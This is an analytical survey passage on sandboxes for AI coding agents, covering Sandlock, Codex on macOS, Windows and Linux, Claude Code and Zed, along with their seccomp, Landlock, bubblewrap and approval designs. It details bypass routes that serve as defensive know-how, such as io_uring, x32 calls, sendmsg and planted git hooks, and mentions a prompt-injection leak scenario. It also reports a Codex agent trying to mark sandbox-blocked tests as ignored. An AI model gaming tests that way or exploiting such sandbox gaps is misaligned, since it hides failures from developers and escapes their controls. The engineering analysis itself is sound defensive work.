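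*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) combines most of these mechanisms in one Linux sandbox for coding agents. The sandbox needs no administrator rights, containers or namespaces. Its developers also evaluated it. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock, and Zheng is at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

Sandlock's principle is to "use the earliest enforcement point that can decide a policy soundly". If a policy can be decided before the program starts, a fixed kernel rule enforces it. If the decision depends on something that happens later, the filter pauses the call and a supervisor decides. If neither can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the call.

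| Decision | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| Which directories a process can read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it can use, if no rule names a host | Landlock |
| Which calls it can never make | seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it can contact | Supervisor |
| Which web requests it can send | Local proxy, with the supervisor redirecting connections to it |
| Which program it can start, and with what arguments | Supervisor |
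| How many processes and how much memory it can use | Supervisor |
| Whether to keep the changes it makes to files | Supervisor |

Sandlock won't start without version 6 of Landlock's interface. Salaün recommends that most software instead apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and keep running. If a developer's kernel is too old, Salaün's approach gives weaker protection, while Sandlock's gives no sandbox at all. For an agent that runs strangers' code, refusing to start seems safer, provided the developer doesn't respond by turning the sandbox off.

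Sandlock deliberately keeps the list of calls it always refuses short. Landlock already controls files, network ports and some communication between processes, so the filter covers only calls that have no Landlock equivalent. Every other call either goes to the supervisor or proceeds, which makes the filter a denylist. A denylist fits Wang and Zheng's threat model, which trusts the kernel and excludes attacks on flaws in it. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs that belong to different customers.

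### How Sandlock handles pointers

The supervisor makes the `connect` call itself. It duplicates the program's socket, copies the destination address once, checks that copy and uses it to connect. Sandlock looks up each permitted host name when the sandbox starts and keeps those addresses for the whole run, so an attacker can't later point a permitted name at a different machine. Sandlock doesn't accept patterns such as `*.example.com`.

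One address can serve many websites, and a rule that allows the address allows all of them. Sandlock can also check the host, method and path of each web request through its local proxy. For encrypted traffic, the confined programs must trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it.

The supervisor can't make `execve` on a program's behalf, because the call replaces the program that makes it. Sandlock instead uses `ptrace` to freeze every thread and process that could change the arguments, then reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call with EPERM. Sandlock has to track every new process to know which ones to freeze. For `clone3`, the supervisor reads the flags from the structure in memory, which Chromium's filter can't do.

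Wang and Zheng use the arguments to detect when the work enters a new stage. For example, `npm install` needs the network, but the tests that follow may not. When the supervisor detects that the test runner has started, the agent's software can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng don't rely on program names to stop an attack, because a script can evade a rule against `curl` by renaming the program or writing its own. The supervisor may miss some changes of stage, but the restrictions it adds apply whatever a program is called.

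### Separate sandboxes for separate stages

Some attacks don't require a hostile program. If an agent can read private data, read web pages written by strangers and send data out, it may follow instructions hidden in a page to leak the private data. Limiting one process doesn't help if its job requires all three abilities.

Sandlock lets a developer split a job into stages, each with its own rules, and connect them with pipes. In one example, the first stage runs `cat` and can read a secret file. It sends the contents to a second stage, which runs `tr` to convert the text to capitals and has no access to the file's directory. An attacker who takes over `tr` can use the text that arrives through the pipe but can't open anything in that directory.

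The same method could deny network access to the stage that reads web pages, and deny private data to the stage that uses the network. But the developer has to find a workable way to divide the task into stages. Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipes, so a hijacked stage can send misleading text to the next one.

A stage can also work on a provisional copy of the project. The supervisor intercepts the stage's writes and stores them in a separate directory, and the developer can later accept or discard them. Sandlock can't take back data that the stage has already sent over the network.

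### Sandlock's measured cost

Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with an unconfined program and with Docker on an ordinary six-core workstation running Linux 6.18. Redis is a database that answers many small requests.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `echo` | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of unconfined speed |
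| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | about 76% of unconfined speed |
| Time within which Redis answers 99% of requests | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | roughly three times as long |
| Small network message and reply, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the low startup overhead is useful. The Redis results are less informative about development work, because a running server sends few calls to the supervisor and the test used Sandlock's default fixed rules. In the last row, the supervisor handles each message. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a language-model request, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

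These delays could matter when a program opens many files. When Sandlock uses its default method of storing writes separately, the supervisor also handles `openat`. If that added the same 35 microseconds to each call, a build that opened 100,000 files would take 3.5 seconds longer. Wang and Zheng did not time a build, so the actual delay could be longer or shorter.

The paper also reports ten checks of whether the rules worked, such as trying to read a forbidden file, connect to an unlisted host or start too many processes. Sandlock gave the right result each time. But these were ordinary requests, and the paper reports no attempt to win the argument race or to attack the supervisor, which reads memory that hostile code controls.

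Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner pytest worked without changes once they had access to their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of other development tools to later work. Debuggers would be a useful test, because Linux allows a process only one tracer at a time. A program running under `strace` might not be able to start another program if Sandlock has to freeze it first.

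## Profiles made for known applications, tried on a coding agent

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for coding agents from the start. For Codex on macOS, OpenAI instead began with a deny-by-default Seatbelt profile modelled on Chrome's, then added the permissions that development tools turned out to need. On Windows, it considered but rejected a sandbox made for known applications. Both Codex cases test whether developers can extend a narrow profile to cover an agent's shell.

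### Chromium's renderer profile on macOS

Chromium's Mac processes share a common profile, and each type of process adds its own rules. The common profile, Chromium (2017), is an allowlist. It lets a process execute only its own program file and send signals only to itself. No rule permits forking, so forking is denied by default. The profile also lists 44 sysctls by name, plus one family of them. Sysctls are system queries that return facts about the machine, such as the number of processors.

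Chromium's *renderer.sb* (2017) adds access to what a renderer needs to draw pages, including fonts, colour profiles and shared graphics buffers. According to a comment in the file, macOS permits a few operations by default, such as reading information about processes. The profile therefore denies them explicitly before allowing the parts that a renderer uses.

Mac programs can read user preferences through a background service called `cfprefsd`. Chromium's common profile blocks access to this service so that Apple's preferences library reads the files from inside the confined process instead. Seatbelt's file rules then control which preferences the process can read.

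To write a profile for a new type of process, Chromium's developers run it with logging switched on and look at what Seatbelt refuses. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* gives them three choices for each refusal:

1. Grant the access.
2. Have the process ask the browser process for it.
3. Change the code so that it no longer tries.

OpenAI can't rewrite Python or a compiler, so for most development tools only the first choice remains. Codex can also ask the user to approve a command, but asking often would defeat much of the purpose of an agent.

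Seatbelt can restrict individual system calls, as an example in Chromium's guide shows, but neither the common profile nor the renderer's does so. The macOS comparison therefore covers operations such as signalling a process or reading a file, and gives little information about how much kernel code each program can reach.

### Semaphores for Python

Python's `multiprocessing` module lets a program divide its work among several processes. The processes can take turns using a shared resource with a semaphore, a counter that the operating system maintains. *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, August 2025) reported that a short test script failed inside Codex's sandbox. The script was supposed to create a lock, start a second process and have that process take the lock, but it stopped at the first step with the error "Operation not permitted".

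Hao found that creating the lock opened a semaphore, which the sandbox apparently treated as a disk write even though no file appeared. The fix was one rule, `(allow ipc-posix-sem)`, commented "Added on top of Chrome profile". Hao had asked ChatGPT whether the change was safe, and asked reviewers to look at it closely.

Chromium's renderer profile has no such rule, but another Chromium profile once did. That profile, *nacl loader* (2011), confined the process that ran Native Client applications, which were compiled programs that websites could supply. Like OpenAI, its developers were confining programs written by other people, and they allowed semaphores because those programs might use them.

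Hao's rule covers every semaphore, while a renderer can read only the three shared-memory objects named in its profile. The failed script shows that Python needed a semaphore, but Hao doesn't mention trying a narrower rule, so it doesn't show that Python needed access to all of them.

### Eight additions, several of them for Bazel

*core: expand default sandbox* (Rose, 2025) widened the sandbox again on 12 September 2025, adding eight permissions. Rose considered whatever Chrome grants its renderers "fair game for codex commands", but also added permissions that Chrome doesn't grant them. Rose added four of the eight for Bazel, a build tool that keeps a server running on the developer's machine.

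| Addition | In Chromium's renderer profile? | Rose's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signal any process in the same sandbox | No, only itself | Commands start child and background processes |
| Read user preferences | Yes | Chromium allows it |
| Read all information about processes in the same sandbox | Partly: basic information, but about any process | Bazel waits for other processes to exit |
| Query every processor feature | Partly: 11 named queries | It seems harmless, and Codex can't predict which features matter |
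| Query system load, processes and network routes | No | Bazel waits for child processes and contacts its local server |
| Open a power-management driver | Yes | Bazel needs it to start |
| Look up user information | Yes | Chromium allows it |
| Contact the power-management service | No, although Chromium's graphics process can | Bazel needs it to start |

Rose wrote that most of the additions were in Chromium's renderer profile, but only three of the eight match it fully. The process-information rule lets a Codex command read more kinds of information than Chromium's rule allows but, unlike Chromium's, only about processes in the command's own sandbox.

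The signal rule is wider because a test runner has to stop tests that hang, whereas a renderer has no child processes to stop. The extra process information is needed because a tool that starts other programs has to detect when they finish.

Rose's reason for the processor queries bears most directly on whether a program is known in advance. A website can use small details of a visitor's machine to recognise it later, so Chromium limits what a renderer can find out about the machine. This doesn't break the renderer because Chromium's developers know which processor features their code checks for. Rose wrote of Codex that "we don't have either that restriction or that advantage." Any compiler or numerical library that Codex runs might check for a feature OpenAI's engineers had never considered.

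Rose was less certain of other reasons, writing "i believe" when explaining that Bazel needed the new system queries for its child processes and local server. Rose also guessed that the power-management access had to do with sleeping and waking. Bazel may have needed fewer permissions than it received.

### Terminals, processor names and preferences

OpenAI continued to add permissions as users found more failures. In December 2025, *feat: update sandbox policy to allow TTY* permitted `ioctl` requests on terminals that Codex had opened before the sandbox took effect. A sandboxed Python interpreter could already read from and write to its terminal, but it needed `ioctl` to detect that it was connected to a terminal and show a prompt.

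On Linux, Chromium permits one terminal request for the same check. Codex's macOS rule permits all terminal requests, including `TIOCSTI`, which can insert characters into a terminal's input as though the user had typed them. The engineers accepted this risk because a process needs an open descriptor for a terminal to insert characters into its input, and Codex gives a command only the terminal meant for its session.

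A later change, *Added seatbelt policy rule to allow os.cpus*, allowed four more system queries, including those for the processor's brand name and the computer's model. Without them, some tools failed silently or misidentified the processor. For example, they installed programs for Intel processors on Macs with Apple's own chips. This error is harder to diagnose than the Python failure because the installation can appear to succeed. The Mojo compiler's crash inside Codex had a similar cause.

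Rose had wondered whether to allow every system query, but this later change still added four queries by name. The engineers thought the change was unlikely to increase the risk, except by exposing more kernel code that might contain bugs.

*[feat] add seatbelt permission files* also reversed Chromium's deliberate block on `cfprefsd`, letting Codex's commands contact the service by default. Chromium's reason for blocking it matters less here, because Codex's commands can already read nearly every file, including preference files. That reason would matter more if a developer had limited which files a command could read.

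The same change created optional permissions for controlling other applications, using accessibility features and accessing the calendar. In March 2026, *permissions: remove macOS seatbelt extension profiles* (bolinfest, 2026) removed these options because OpenAI no longer wanted to offer them. A fixed permission to read preferences remained.

### The parts that stayed narrow

The following table compares Chromium's renderer profile with Codex's default rules for a command that can write to the workspace.

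| Operation | Chromium renderer | Codex command |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | Only its own program file, and no forking | Any program, which inherits the profile |
| Signals | Only itself | Any process in the same sandbox |
| Semaphores | None | All |
| System queries | 46 named queries and one family | Named queries and several families |
| Reading files | Listed system files, fonts and its own files | Nearly everything |
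| Writing files | Little beyond a log file and a few devices | The workspace and temporary files, with exceptions |
| Network | Two local logging sockets | None |

Codex is much more permissive about running programs and reading files, but it still limits writing and blocks the network unless the user permits it. When network access is off, the version of Codex's profile generator in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* normally adds no network rules, so the profile blocks access by default. If the user routes traffic through a proxy on the same machine, the generator adds a rule for the proxy's port.

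The limits on writing also block some ordinary development work. Since August 2025, Codex has made the workspace's `.git` directory read-only on macOS. As a result, `git commit` fails by default and Codex has to ask the user for permission, according to *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*. The engineers were presumably concerned that an agent could alter scripts that git runs from that directory, and that the developer could later trigger them outside the sandbox. The *codex-core* documentation from March 2026 still lists `.git` as read-only, along with Codex's own `.codex` directory.

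Read access can also be restricted, though OpenAI kept full-disk access as the default when it introduced this option in *feat: make sandbox read access configurable with ReadOnlyAccess*. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, a developer limits access to the project's own files and the minimal system files that common tools need, hides files that may contain passwords, and allows connections to only a few named domains. The developer needs to know something about the project, but not every program the agent will run.

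BoxLite, which runs programs in small virtual machines, adapted Codex's base profile for a program its developers know, BoxLite's own helper program. The adapted profile still permits forking and running other programs, but its file rules list the paths that the helper uses. *boxlite 0.9.3* includes a test that fails if the profile permits all of `/usr` or `/System`. Codex's base profile therefore doesn't require the broad file access that Codex allows.

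Codex's change history comes from engineers at one company, who usually stopped once the failing tool worked and had little reason to look for the smallest rule that would have been enough. Lix, a package manager that builds software from source, provides some evidence from outside OpenAI. Its macOS sandbox also starts by refusing everything, then permits forking, every system query, all semaphores and shared memory, and signals within the sandbox. Lix's developers faced a similar range of build tools and chose even broader rules in several places. This makes it more likely that builds need these kinds of access, although the developers may also have preferred a short profile to a minimal one.

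### Why OpenAI rejected AppContainer

When engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. In May 2026, Wiesen described the search for an alternative in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

Windows already had AppContainer, which limits an application to a set of capabilities, such as access to the internet. Wiesen liked that the operating system itself enforced the boundary, but he called AppContainer "the wrong shape for the problem". It suits "apps that know, up front, exactly what they need to access", while Codex runs shells, git, Python, package managers and whatever other programs the agent chooses.

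OpenAI also rejected a disposable virtual machine and a scheme based on integrity levels, the labels Windows uses to rank how trusted processes and files are. A low-integrity process can't write to a file with a higher level. Codex could have run commands at low integrity and given the workspace the same label, but then every other low-integrity process on the machine could have written to the developer's source code.

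### Write-restricted tokens

OpenAI's replacement controls where a command can write, whatever program it runs. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and each file has an access list specifying which SIDs can read or change it. A running process has a token that records its identity and privileges.

For the first prototype, OpenAI created a SID named `sandbox-write`, which belonged to no real user. Codex gave this SID permission to write in the workspace, except in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. It then ran each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows perform two checks before it allows a write:

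```
allow the write if:
    the user has permission
    and at least one SID on the token's restricted list has permission
```

The restricted list contained three SIDs: `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a group that Windows uses for general permissions. These examples assume that the user has permission to change all four locations:

| Location | Permission from the restricted list | Result |
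|---|---|---|
| `project\src\parser.py` | `sandbox-write` | Succeeds |
| `project\.git\config` | None, because Codex denies it to `sandbox-write` | Fails |
| `Documents\notes.txt` | None | Fails |
| A shared folder that anyone can change | Everyone | Succeeds |

Wiesen doesn't discuss the last case, but it follows from having Everyone on the list. Reading requires only the first check, so a command could read almost anything the user could, including private keys. That matches Codex's default on macOS.

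Windows applies the same restrictions to every process that the command starts, so OpenAI doesn't need to know whether the agent will run a compiler or a program it wrote a minute earlier. Changing the rules can be slow for a large workspace, though, because on Windows Codex has to edit access lists on the developer's actual files. On macOS, it can generate a new profile for each command instead.

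### A separate account for the firewall

The prototype's network protection was much weaker. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, made git's SSH connections fail, and placed substitutes for the `ssh` and `scp` programs ahead of the real ones. These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself, as even harmless programs with their own network code might.

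Windows Firewall could block such connections, but it couldn't apply a rule to processes whose restricted list contained `sandbox-write`. The rules that it could apply did not fit:

- A rule for the user's account would also block the developer's own programs.
- A rule for `python.exe` would block Python outside the sandbox as well as inside it.
- A rule for port 443 would leave every other port open.

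OpenAI solved this by running commands under a different Windows account. Codex now creates two such accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the first. This setup requires administrator rights, which the prototype had avoided.

Windows users normally can't read one another's personal directories, so during set-up Codex also gives the new sandbox accounts any missing permissions to read the developer's personal directory and the main system and program directories. This can take so long that Codex does it in the background.

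Starting a command became more complicated too. Codex runs under the developer's account and couldn't reliably start a process with a restricted token belonging to another account. It now works in two stages:

1. Codex starts a small helper program under the sandbox account, without a restricted token.
2. The helper creates a write-restricted token from its own token and uses it to start the command.

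Like filesystem and network rules on Linux, the token and the firewall do little to protect the kernel from a hostile install script.

Wiesen argues against AppContainer on the grounds that Codex runs a wide variety of programs, but gives no results from running git or a compiler inside one. Windows lets a file's owner add an AppContainer's SID to the file's access list, much as Codex does with `sandbox-write`, and OpenAI's final design needed new read permissions on several large directories anyway. A developer could therefore give an AppContainer access to a workspace and its tools without knowing which programs would run. Those programs might still fail for other reasons, as Bazel did on macOS when it needed a power-management service, and finding such failures would take the same kind of trial and error.

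## The filters and rules that coding agents use on Linux

On Windows, Codex relies on file permissions and a firewall. On Linux it also has a very permissive seccomp filter. With network access off, which is the default, the filter blocks 19 system calls outright and two more for most types of socket, and it allows every other call.

The full list appears in docs.rs' *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, the code of a separate project that reuses Codex's sandbox, and it matches OpenAI's own code. The version OpenAI used in February 2026 refused 17 of the listed calls outright, and an April change, recorded in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), added the other two.

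Codex confines a command in three steps:

1. It starts a helper program, `codex-linux-sandbox`.
2. The helper runs bubblewrap, which builds the new namespaces and directory tree and then runs the helper again inside them.
3. This inner copy gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs the filter and replaces itself with the command.

The filter comes last because bubblewrap is installed on some machines to start with administrator rights, which it couldn't obtain after step 3. Only the command and its descendants inherit the filter, so Codex itself stays unfiltered.

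### The calls that Codex refuses

| Calls | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `ptrace` | Controlling another process |
| `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Reading and writing another process's memory |
| `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | Queuing input and output requests |
| `connect`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `accept4` | Making and receiving connections |
| `sendto`, `sendmmsg`, `recvmmsg` | Sending and receiving data |
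| `getpeername`, `getsockname`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt`, `shutdown` | Inspecting, configuring and closing connections |

The filter permits the two conditional calls, `socket` and `socketpair`, only for Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. It can't check the address in a `connect` call, so it refuses that call altogether. A command can therefore create a Unix socket but can't connect it to `ssh-agent` or the Docker daemon.

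Codex blocks `ptrace` because a confined program could use it to take over a process that has no filter and make system calls through that process. Bubblewrap already hides processes outside the sandbox, so the rule matters most when Codex runs without bubblewrap. The rule also prevents the agent from using a debugger or `strace` inside the sandbox.

The two `process_vm` calls can read or change another process's memory without a debugger. OpenAI blocked them to protect the long-running helper processes that carry traffic to Codex's network proxy. The helpers run as the same user as the command, so a hostile script might have tampered with them. The same change marked the helpers as "non-dumpable", which makes Linux refuse most such access.

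The `io_uring` entries fix a weakness typical of denylists. A program can use `io_uring` to create and connect a socket by writing requests into memory it shares with the kernel. Seccomp doesn't check these requests because they aren't system calls, so a filter that refuses `connect` but permits `io_uring` can leave the network open. OpenAI added the three entries on 6 February 2026, before bubblewrap became the default. Before OpenAI added them, the filter was the main barrier to the network, and a program could probably have bypassed it on any kernel that supported these requests.

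Codex's source also has no check for x32, the variant calling convention that lets a program make a system call under a different number. Codex passes its rules to a library called seccompiler, which turns them into BPF. Unless seccompiler adds a check, a program could use x32 to evade the denylist on kernels that support it.

### Why `recvfrom` stays available

The source contains a commented-out rule against `recvfrom`, which receives data from a socket. According to the comment beside it, the call is needed by some tools such as `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code for common mistakes.

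The comment dates from August 2025, when an engineer found that clippy wouldn't run inside Codex. A trace in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) shows that clippy called `socketpair` to create two connected Unix sockets for communicating with a child process, and the filter returned EPERM. Another trace showed the same error for `recvfrom`. The fix permitted Unix socket pairs and `recvfrom`, on the reasoning that a command can't open a network socket to receive from. The engineer noted that somebody should still check whether a command could inherit an open socket.

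In December 2025, OpenAI also permitted `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`, which another tool needed. The engineer, Michael Bolin, argued that these calls didn't let a command do anything it couldn't already do with `send` and `recv`. On x86-64 this is only partly true, because the C library implements `send` with `sendto`, which the filter blocks. `sendmsg` can also specify a destination address, in a structure that the filter can't read. A command could therefore message a local service that accepts messages from unconnected Unix sockets, such as a system logger.

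Bolin's broader argument is stronger. He wrote that the right defence is "preventing access to the potentially hazardous file descriptor in the first place". Chromium's renderer works this way. It can call `sendto`, which Codex blocks, but it can't create a network socket to use with it.

### What changes when the network is on

| Network setting | Refused outright | `socket` | `socketpair` |
|---|---|---|---|
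| Off | 19 calls | Unix only | Unix only |
| On, through Codex's proxy | 6 calls | Internet only | Anything but Unix |
| On, without the proxy | None | Any | Any |

In the last row, Codex installs no filter. Its code treats the filter as part of the network block, so a developer who turns on the network also makes `ptrace` and `io_uring` available. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the proxy is off by default, so changing only the network setting is enough to remove the filter.

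With the proxy on, the six calls that remain blocked are `ptrace`, the two `process_vm` calls and the three for `io_uring`. The command needs `connect` to reach the proxy, which works like this:

1. Bubblewrap gives the command a private network with no route to the outside.
2. A helper inside the sandbox listens on a local port and forwards whatever it receives through a Unix socket.
3. A second helper, outside the sandbox, takes the data from that socket and passes it to the proxy.
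4. Once this bridge is running, the filter blocks new Unix sockets, and the command starts.
5. The command connects to the local port, and the proxy compares the host it asks for with the developer's list.

The bridge uses a Unix socket because processes on separate networks can connect through a socket that has a path in the filesystem. For the same reason, a private network alone wouldn't stop a command from reaching the Docker daemon's socket.

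Blocking Unix sockets also blocks the socket pairs that clippy needed in 2025. Unless clippy has changed, it should fail in proxy mode for the same reason as before.

By default, the proxy also refuses domain names that resolve to private addresses, such as those of other machines on an office network. OpenAI warns that an attacker who controls a domain's DNS records could still change the domain's address after this check.

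Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, which fails in proxy mode. In November 2026, OpenAI added a way to capture these connections on Linux and send them through the proxy, according to commit messages in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026). The feature is off by default and needs access to a device for creating virtual network interfaces, which a container may not provide.

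### From Landlock to bubblewrap

Codex on Linux originally used Landlock for its file rules. A command could read the whole disk but write only to the workspace, other directories the user had listed, and `/dev/null`.

OpenAI's engineers also wanted to protect `.git` inside a writable workspace. Landlock rules can only grant access, and a grant for a directory covers everything beneath it, so a ruleset that makes the project writable can't exclude one subdirectory.

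OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) shows how the engineers got around this. On 14 January they added a step that mounted protected directories as read-only before Landlock took effect. The step needed a user namespace, so the sandbox failed on machines that don't let ordinary users create one. The engineers added a fallback that evening and removed the step the next morning. They added bubblewrap as an option in February and made it the default on 11 March. Landlock remains available as an older alternative for policies it can express.

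A simplified version of the current command looks like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev \
      --bind ~/project ~/project \
      --ro-bind ~/project/.git ~/project/.git \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net --proc /proc sh
```

Codex first mounts the whole filesystem read-only, then makes the project writable, then makes `.git` read-only again. Each mount covers part of the one before it. Codex applies rules from the broadest path to the narrowest, so a developer can make `/repo` writable, hide `/repo/a`, and make `/repo/a/b` writable again.

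Codex also blocks some ways around these rules. In some projects `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too. If a protected directory such as `.codex` doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts `/dev/null` in its place so that a command can't create it.

A developer can also hide files by pattern, for example `**/*.env` for files that often contain passwords. On macOS, Seatbelt checks the pattern whenever a program opens a file. OpenAI explains that Linux mounts need actual paths, so Codex searches for matching files before each command and hides each one it finds. A matching file that appears after the search isn't hidden until Codex starts another command.

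### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic describes two ways to apply it. The built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude Code's file-editing tools, its hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) and any external tool servers still run directly on the machine. The sandbox runtime is a separate program that confines all of Claude Code, including those parts.

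Both options need `socat`, a program that relays data between sockets. It connects the sandbox's private network to a proxy outside the sandbox, much as Codex's helpers do. The runtime blocks all network access until the developer lists permitted domains.

Anthropic's runtime uses seccomp for a narrower purpose than Codex does. According to docs.rs' *sandbox-runtime*, a Rust version of the runtime, the filter blocks Unix sockets by default. On macOS, a developer can permit particular sockets by path. On Linux, the runtime ignores the list of permitted paths because seccomp can't read them, so the developer has to either block all Unix sockets or turn the filter off. A developer whose tests need the Docker daemon therefore has to permit every other Unix socket in the sandbox too.

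When network access is off, Codex allows Unix sockets and blocks internet sockets. Anthropic's filter blocks Unix sockets instead. It can allow internet sockets because bubblewrap has already removed the sandbox's route to the internet, so it only has to cover the local sockets that a private network doesn't isolate.

The runtime also blocks some writes inside the project without any configuration. It protects `.git/hooks`, which contains scripts that git runs automatically, and `.git/config`, which can name programs for git to run. The protected files also include shell start-up files and several of Claude Code's own settings.

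On Linux, the runtime builds this list once, when it starts. The list reliably covers the top level of the project, but the runtime makes only a shallow search for repositories in subdirectories and doesn't add any that the agent creates later. For example, if an agent clones a library into the workspace, a hostile script could add a hook to it. If the developer later commits a change to that library outside the sandbox, the hook runs with the developer's full access. Anthropic advises developers to review anything an unattended session has created.

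### Three policies on `.git`

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also uses bubblewrap on Linux. By default, its agent can't write outside the project, write to `.git` or make network requests. The agent can ask the user for more access and give a reason, but it can't ask for access to `.git` because, according to Zed, a hook there would run outside the sandbox.

| Agent | What it protects in `.git` | Effect on `git commit` |
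|---|---|---|
| Codex | Everything | Needs the user's approval |
| Claude Code's runtime | Hooks and configuration | Should work normally |
| Zed | Everything | The agent can't request the access |

All three rules are meant to prevent the same attack. Anthropic's interferes least with ordinary work, but it depends, as denylists usually do, on someone knowing what to block, in this case the files in `.git` that can cause a program to run. The Codex and Zed rules don't depend on that knowledge, but they block an operation that developers perform many times a day.

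### Codex's filter beside Chromium's

The counts in this table use the 361 system calls in Linux 6.0.8 and assume that Codex's network is off.

| | Chromium's renderer | Codex's shell |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | Block the call and crash | Allow |
| Calls the policy names | About 330 | 21 |
| Calls permitted in some form | 106 | 342 |
| Result of a refusal | An error if ordinary code might try the call, otherwise a crash | Always EPERM |
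| Who handles it | Chromium's own code, or its developers after a crash | The program that made the call, then the agent, then perhaps the user |
| How the process gets other files | It asks the browser process | It opens them directly, within bubblewrap's limits |

Unlike Chromium's developers, who can adapt the renderer to handle refused system calls, OpenAI can't adapt the compilers and test runners that its agent runs. Fewer of these tools fail when the filter allows system calls by default.

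### What a refused call costs in a shell

A sandbox refusal can mislead the agent. An engineer at OpenAI who was using Codex to work on Codex noticed that the agent sometimes tried to mark two failing tests as ignored. The tests failed because each started a small local web server, which the macOS sandbox refused. If the engineer hadn't noticed, the change could have disabled those tests for everyone on the project.

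OpenAI responded by adding an environment variable that indicates when the sandbox has blocked the network. The two tests now check for it and skip themselves. This stops the agent from editing them, but it also means the agent can't find out whether they pass. Other projects benefit only if their own tests check the variable.

On Linux, the filter causes the same failure because it blocks `bind` and `listen`. Blocking them may no longer be necessary, because Bubblewrap already gives the command a private network, where only processes inside the sandbox could reach a server started there. In proxy mode, Codex permits both calls on such a network. The stricter rule probably dates from when Codex had only the filter to block connections.

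OpenAI's commit history records other failures, and most of them had nothing to do with system-call filtering:

| What failed | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| `cargo clippy` | The filter refused `socketpair` and `recvfrom` | Permit both, with pairs limited to Unix sockets |
| `shell-tool-mcp`, a server that runs shell commands for agents | The filter refused `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` | Permit both |
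| git and cryptography libraries that needed random numbers | The new directory tree had no `/dev/urandom` | Add a minimal `/dev` |
| All confined commands on some Ubuntu machines | AppArmor trusted only the system's copy of bubblewrap, and Codex used its own | Prefer the system's copy |
| Commands in a workspace reached through a symbolic link | The starting directory didn't exist inside the sandbox | Start in the real directory |
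| All confined commands where the settings listed a missing directory | Codex refused to start the sandbox | Skip the missing directory |

These are only the failures that somebody reported and an engineer fixed. They show that file and namespace rules can break a shell as badly as a system-call filter can. For example, a tool that needs `/dev/urandom` fails when that file is missing, even if the filter permits all the tool's system calls.

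Cursor users have reported similar trouble. The titles of their forum reports from May 2026 mention broken name lookups, a sandbox that couldn't create its namespaces, and sandbox processes that users couldn't kill. The titles suggest several causes, including AppArmor and, on macOS, refused system queries.

### Approval, and running outside the sandbox

When a command needs something the sandbox forbids, the agent can ask the user to approve it. Installing a package may be the most common case. Course slides from UT Austin warn students that they must turn on network access in Codex or installs will fail.

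An approved command may receive one extra permission or leave the sandbox altogether, depending on what the agent requested. Leaving the sandbox removes the system-call filter, and so does turning on the network without the proxy. A package installation approved either way can therefore run a stranger's install script without the filter.

A stricter filter could make this worse. Suppose OpenAI blocked another 50 system calls, and blocking one of them broke a project's build. The developer would probably approve the build to run outside the sandbox, where it could make all 361 calls and write to any of the developer's files. The stricter filter would add protection against commands that still worked, but the developer would have less protection against the build than before.

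Developers can also make such exceptions permanent. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes rules that let any command beginning with certain words run outside the sandbox, and recommends these over loosening the sandbox for every command. But a rule that lets `npm test` run outside the sandbox also applies to everything in the project's test script, including anything the agent has just added.

A Docker container's restrictions may stop Codex from creating the namespaces or installing the filter that its sandbox uses. In that case, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access, without Codex's own sandbox. Anthropic has a setting for a weaker version of its sandbox in such containers.

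Codex's cloud service avoids the problem with package installation by working in two phases. The set-up phase installs the packages, with access to the network and the user's stored secrets. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious install script could still read them during set-up and send them over the network.

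### Fewer prompts

The agents' developers introduced sandboxes partly so that users would have to approve fewer commands. A developer who has to confirm dozens of harmless commands may stop reading them and then approve a dangerous one, a problem OpenAI calls "approval fatigue". Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company built a sandbox instead of a very detailed list of commands that could run without approval.

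Codex used to offer a policy called `untrusted`, which required the user's approval for any command outside a small set of known safe ones, even if the sandbox would have contained it. OpenAI removed the policy in August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). By default, Codex now requires approval only when a command needs more access than the sandbox gives it.

Codex can also send requests to go beyond the sandbox to a second AI agent, which checks for risks such as data theft, attempts to find passwords and destructive actions. This agent refuses the most dangerous requests and can approve low-risk ones without asking the user. If the review fails or takes too long, the command doesn't run. The agent reviews only these requests, so it doesn't check what a command does with the hundreds of system calls the filter already permits.

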